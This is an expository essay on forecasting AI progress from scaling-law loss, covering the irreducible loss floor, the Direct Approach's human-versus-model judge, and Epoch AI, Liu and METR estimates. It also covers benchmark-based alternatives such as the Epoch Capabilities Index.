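Forecasters use loss to predict three things: how well a larger model will predict text, how it will score on tasks, and when AI will be able to do something transformative or dangerous. An error in the estimated floor has little effect on short extrapolations of loss or task scores. It can have a much larger effect on forecasts of when transformative or dangerous AI will arrive, although those forecasts depend even more on other guesses.

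### The next model's loss and scores

The best-known forecast of loss concerned GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report on the model, OpenAI described fitting

loss = a × C^b + c

where C is the computation used in training, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The runs behind the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and tested it on code from its own codebase that was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

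Measuring loss far beyond the range of the data is a demanding test of a fitted curve. The artificial curves A and B from the section on scaling laws differ by at most 0.01 nats within that range, but by 0.16 nats at 10,000 times the scale of the largest run. An accurate measurement at that scale would rule out at least one of them, but other combinations of floor and exponent would still fit.

The second step of a task-score forecast doesn't need the floor, since the curve relating loss to score uses the total loss. The floor affects the result only through the predicted loss. The table uses the same S-shaped curve, with k = 6 and L₀ = 2.0, to convert the losses from curves A and B to scores.

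| Computation, as a multiple of the largest run | Loss, curve A | Loss, curve B | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 47% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 1.90 | 1.74 | 73% | 87% |
| No limit | 1.80 | 1.50 | 83% | 96% |

For a run ten times the size of the largest one, the choice of floor changes the forecast by 4 points, about as much as the typical error that Bhagia and colleagues reported for single benchmarks. Kaplan recommends loss for this kind of forecast, to predict a model's strength after pretraining. The floor starts to matter in forecasts for much larger runs, and it also determines the best score that any amount of computation could achieve.

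### From reducible loss to the length of a text

Forecasting transformative AI from loss requires a way to decide how low the loss must be. In 2021 Matthew Barnett tried extrapolating past improvements in perplexity to a "human-level" value, which he identified with the entropy of text. Under a scaling law with a constant term, this target is unreachable because the loss reaches the constant only with unlimited computation. In 2023 he and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, a method for estimating how close to the floor the loss must get. Epoch AI turned it into a forecasting model.

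In this method, an imagined judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a language model wrote it. The judge starts with even odds. If a person would have written the next token with 2% probability and the model with 1%, the odds in favour of a person double. An ideal judge knows both probabilities at every step.

When a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

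(average of −log q) − (average of −log p) = loss − entropy

per token, where q is the model's probability and p is the person's. This is the reducible loss. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, derives the approximate length of text that the judge needs:

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) ÷ reducible loss

This length is an average because the odds fluctuate as more of the text is read, and some texts will be identifiable much sooner. Halving the reducible loss doubles the average length.

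The Direct Approach then treats this length as a measure of ability. It counts the model as competent at a task if a judge needs more text to identify the model than the task involves. Barnett and Besiroglu chose the task of writing scientific papers because they thought software was most likely to transform the economy by automating science. A scaling law then gives the computation needed to reach the required reducible loss.

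### The same model with two floors

Chinchilla's loss is an estimated 0.25 or 0.16 nats per token above the floor, depending on which of the two published fits to the data of Hoffmann and colleagues is used. An ideal judge would need about 19 tokens under the first fit, or 29 under the second, to reach odds of 100 to 1 (a natural logarithm of 4.6), which is a sentence or two of text in either case.

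The disagreement grows as the target gets harder. At a reducible loss of 0.025 nats, the judge would need about 184 tokens, roughly the length of an abstract. The computation figures in the table come from minimising the two reducible terms of each fit, where computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor, nats per token | 1.69 | 1.82 |
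| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Tokens needed for odds of 100 to 1 | 19 | 29 |
| Computation for a reducible loss of 0.025, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | 2,500,000 | 30,000 |
| Training tokens at that point | 9.7 quadrillion | 200 trillion |

The answers differ by a factor of about 80, although the two fits predict almost the same total loss for Chinchilla. The corrected fit has a higher floor, which leaves less reducible loss to remove. Its reducible loss also falls faster, as computation to the power −0.178, compared with −0.154 in the original fit.

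It is easy to miss this dependence because the Direct Approach never uses the floor itself, only the other two terms of the scaling law. But a fit divides the same measured losses among all three terms, so whatever it leaves out of the floor ends up in the reducible part. Epoch AI did allow for some uncertainty, by giving A and B a standard deviation of 25 each and the two exponents 0.05. The corrected value of B, 2,085, is 67 of those standard deviations from the value used. This sounds worse than it is, because B and its exponent rose together and their effects partly cancel. (Epoch AI also gives A as 306, where Hoffmann and colleagues printed 406. If this is more than a misprint, it lowers the computation required by a little over half.)

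*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year as methods improve. At that rate, a factor of 80 in computation shifts a forecast date by only about two and a half years, and by less if developers also spend more on computation each year. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it may not hold for loss.

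### From length to a date

No human judge knows the exact probabilities, so the Direct Approach multiplies the ideal judge's reading length by a "slowdown factor". Epoch AI had no measurements of this factor, so it polled its own staff. The resulting distribution has a median of 53, with 15% of the probability below 9.84 and 15% above 290. In another internal poll, staff estimated how many tokens a model must sustain to count as transformative. The 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale.

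Take the middle of both distributions and let the judge stop at odds of 10 to 1. The reducible loss must then be

53.1 × ln 10 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 0.006 nats.

Under the original fit, this takes about 2 × 10³⁴ operations, and under the corrected fit about 6 × 10³¹, roughly 300 times fewer. But moving the slowdown factor, which reflects how quickly people spot machine-written text, from 9.84 to 290 changes the requirement under the original fit by a factor of nearly 4 billion. The unknown floor is therefore a serious problem for this forecast, but uncertainty about the slowdown factor is a much larger one.

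Liu made a rough estimate of the slowdown factor from a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading an estimated 30 to 50 tokens, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Under the original scaling law, GPT-4's reducible loss is about 0.14 nats if it trained on 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the players were 5 to 14 times slower than an ideal judge. The estimate is shaky because the bots ran on several models, OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training computation, and a chatbot with a post-trained personality isn't producing samples of web text. Still, it is based on behaviour, and it is well below Epoch AI's median. Lowering the factor from 53 to 10 multiplies the required computation by about 50,000.

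With a factor of 10, Liu calculates that GPT-4 could pass for human over about 150 words. A scientific paper is about 27 times as long. A hundredfold increase in computation only doubles the length over which a model could pass for human, so matching a paper's length would take 2 billion times GPT-4's computation. Liu estimates that this would cost 200 years of the world's economic output and concludes that the first human-level AI will not be a scaled-up GPT.

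The corrected fit changes that figure a lot. With its steeper decline, the same 27-fold increase would take about 100 million times GPT-4's computation, which would cost about 11 years of world output. That is still far too expensive, so Liu's conclusion holds, at least for models that improve through scale alone.

Epoch AI's model is more optimistic because it includes algorithmic progress. It also treats the Direct Approach's estimate of the computation required as an upper bound, so it shifts its own estimates lower, and it adds projections of spending and hardware. Its final version gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. The median had been 2036 in May 2023. Later revisions to algorithmic progress, investment and the treatment of the upper bound moved it seven years earlier, without any change to the floor.

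In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, tried the corrected scaling law in Epoch AI's published code. The forecast date for transformative AI moved earlier, as one would expect from a higher floor, and much earlier if the fit included the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues had dropped. The group warned that the code did not match the online model, so only the direction of the change is informative. In the online model, seemingly reasonable changes to the slowdown factor and the required length made the median date a few decades later.

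The Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses superforecasters' estimates for some of its inputs. Superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests, put the chance at 3.75% when asked directly. Epoch AI never presented the Direct Approach's output as its overall view, and Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

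### Does passing for human imply ability?

The premise of the Direct Approach is that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert must be as good as the expert. If the model were worse at something, a judge could use that weakness to identify it. This argument is hard to dispute if the judge is ideal and the reducible loss is exactly zero, at least as a claim about the text.

Science is a bad example, though, because a paper's results come from work done outside the text. Suppose that half of all drugs of a certain type work. A researcher runs a trial of one and reports the result. A model that has run no trial writes a paper about the same drug, with realistic data, and reports success half of the time. Its probabilities are correct given everything before the results section, so its reducible loss on that section is zero. No judge could identify the model from the text, but it has learned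 nothing about the drug. For any reader who hasn't seen the trial, the result is part of the paper's entropy, which the Direct Approach subtracts from the loss as a first step.

Barnett conceded to critics that science takes more than thinking well. He said he mainly wanted to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches, and the premise is more plausible for that purpose. A proof or derivation contains everything a judge needs to check it, so the judge would notice a persistent weakness. A model that reasons well could also run the trial if it had a laboratory.

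The slowdown factor undermines the premise even for reasoning. At the median factor of 53, an ideal judge would have 53 times the evidence needed to identify the model by the time the human expert identified it. The evidence the expert missed consists of real differences between the model's text and a person's, and some of those differences may be mistakes. The less the judge notices, the longer the model passes and the earlier the forecast date, so if the judge noticed nothing, the forecast would count every existing model as transformative.

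The calculation also uses the loss on human-written text, whereas a judge trying to detect a model reads text the model wrote. Liu's derivation treats the two as interchangeable when the model is close enough to human. But Cao and colleagues found that even large base models' predictions become less certain as the models continue their own text, so a judge could detect a model much sooner than its loss suggests.

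The scaling law is another weak point because it describes a mixture of web pages, books and news, and nobody had measured one for scientific papers. Other critics pointed out that an important paper differs from earlier ones, so a model could match the existing literature very well without ever writing an important paper.

A model can be very capable even if its writing is easy to tell from a human's, as is usually the case with chatbots. The Direct Approach does not infer that such a model lacks ability, which is why Epoch AI calls its result a "soft upper bound" on the computation required. For example, OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026, and that work is no less groundbreaking if a judge can tell that a model wrote it.

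### How much of the gap has OpenAI closed?

OpenAI's reported loss on its own code fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for the model it linked to those mathematical results. The share of the reducible loss that this drop removed depends on the floor, which nobody has measured, so the table uses two possible values. In the last column, "length" is the amount of text an ideal judge would need.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.99 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Share removed | Growth in length |
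|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 68% | 3.1 times |

Both floors fit everything OpenAI has published. The only firm constraint is that the floor can't be much above 0.732, the loss of the unreleased November 2026 model, unless that model had memorised part of the test.

A forecaster can't use a floor estimated from English text for code. The fitted constants for English, 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token, are more than twice the losses of OpenAI's recent models on code, because code is more regular than prose and the tokenizers differ. A floor for code in general wouldn't work either, because each company's test has its own floor, which depends on the habits of the company's programmers and on how much of the surrounding code the model sees.

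The floor limits how long the loss can keep falling at a steady rate. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and overfeed.news reports that OpenAI thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. At the 2026 rate of 0.156 nats a year, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.69 in about three months, to 0.65 in about six months, and to 0.50 in about a year and a half. The linear decline would therefore have to slow by mid-2027 if the floor is 0.65, but could last until the spring of 2028 if it is 0.50.

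The amount of computation needed to reach 0.69 is just as uncertain. If methods stay the same and the reducible loss falls with computation at the rate Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted, getting from 0.732 to 0.69 takes about 4 times as much computation with a floor of 0.50 and about 100 times as much with a floor of 0.65. A proper fit would narrow this difference, since a lower floor goes with a slower decline. OpenAI could do that fit, but outsiders can't because they don't know how much computation each model used.

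The Direct Approach implies that language models gain the most from the last reductions in loss, so on that view the second row of the table does not mean that they have used up two-thirds of their potential. The length over which a model's text passes for human is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, so it grows fastest near the floor. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would multiply that length by 1.4 if the floor is 0.50, and by 2.75 if the floor is 0.65, even though the higher floor leaves less loss to remove.

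Whether or not one accepts the Direct Approach, a model whose loss is near the floor may still have much capability to gain. On tasks that require a long exact answer, most of the gain in success comes when the loss is already small, and reinforcement learning can add abilities without changing the loss. A model that reached the floor would predict text far better than any person, so the floor does not mark human-level performance.

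### The 2021 argument about smooth curves

The dispute over what can be predicted from OpenAI's curve repeats one from 2021, when Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to improve along trends that people could see in advance. Perplexity was an obvious example, since it had fallen smoothly as models grew, even for GPT-3, whose abilities were surprising. Yudkowsky thought the smoothness proved little, because nobody had known beforehand what a model with a given perplexity would be able to do.

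One critic of the trend argued that people had chosen bits per character as a measure only after seeing that models with better scores were better models. A defender replied that the measure had always been a graded version of Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, and that few people had extrapolated it earlier because the models of the time still made grammatical errors. The defender compared loss to the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have predicted from that trend the transistor density at which the iPhone would appear, but anyone who trusted the trend knew that computing would keep producing surprises.

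This defence gives up on knowing roughly where a dangerous ability lies, which is what matters most for safety. Yudkowsky raised the same objection five years later, in his 2026 remark about OpenAI's figures.

The gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 are also hard to reconcile with the defence. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed over that period, so a forecaster watching only loss would have expected little change in capability. But Epoch AI reports that the score on its Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 to 152.0, a gain of about 26 points. The earlier step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 nats and raised the index by only about 7 points. Knowing the exact floor would not have helped anyone predict the later 26-point gain.

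### Forecasts that do without a floor

The simplest way to avoid the floor is to extrapolate a measure of ability instead of loss. Ho and colleagues describe the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, along with a slope. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores no better than guessing, one far above it scores close to 100%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise in between. Fitting all these numbers at once to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models lets the researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

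The index shows an acceleration that does not appear in OpenAI's loss curve. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. The acceleration began in April 2024, which Epoch AI notes roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months.

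The main attraction of loss is that it covers everything in the text, whether or not anyone has thought to test for it. The index lacks this advantage because it is built from benchmarks, which cover only what their designers include. Developers can also train for benchmarks, and someone must keep writing harder ones as models approach full marks on the old ones. Ho and colleagues admit that a single number oversimplifies a model's capability. A model's score might not change if it got much better at biology and slightly worse at everything else. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, since nobody knows which abilities come with a score of 190. And while loss must stop falling somewhere, nothing in the index indicates when its rise will slow.

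Task length is easier to interpret than loss. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that a model can complete about half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. People can understand "eight hours of a software engineer's work" without knowing what perplexity is, and a forecaster can ask when models will complete tasks that take an expert a month.

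METR's measurements are clear, but they cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly software engineering. A model that succeeds half the time at a day's programming may be much better or worse at planning a laboratory experiment. The measurements are also slow and expensive. METR says that limited capacity can delay its results for some time after a model's release, and that it skips some models entirely.

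The choice of tasks also affects the estimates somewhat. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error.

Extrapolating task length also depends on the growth rate, which has been hard to estimate. METR originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. With the new tasks, growth since 2024 looked much faster, about tenfold a year by one estimate. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, two years of growth gives about 54 hours at the slower rate and 500 at the faster one. Around the start of 2026, one forecaster extrapolated the slower trend, raised the result somewhat in case progress had sped up, and predicted 24 hours for the end of the year. A month later, the forecaster wrote that this had been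 an underestimate.
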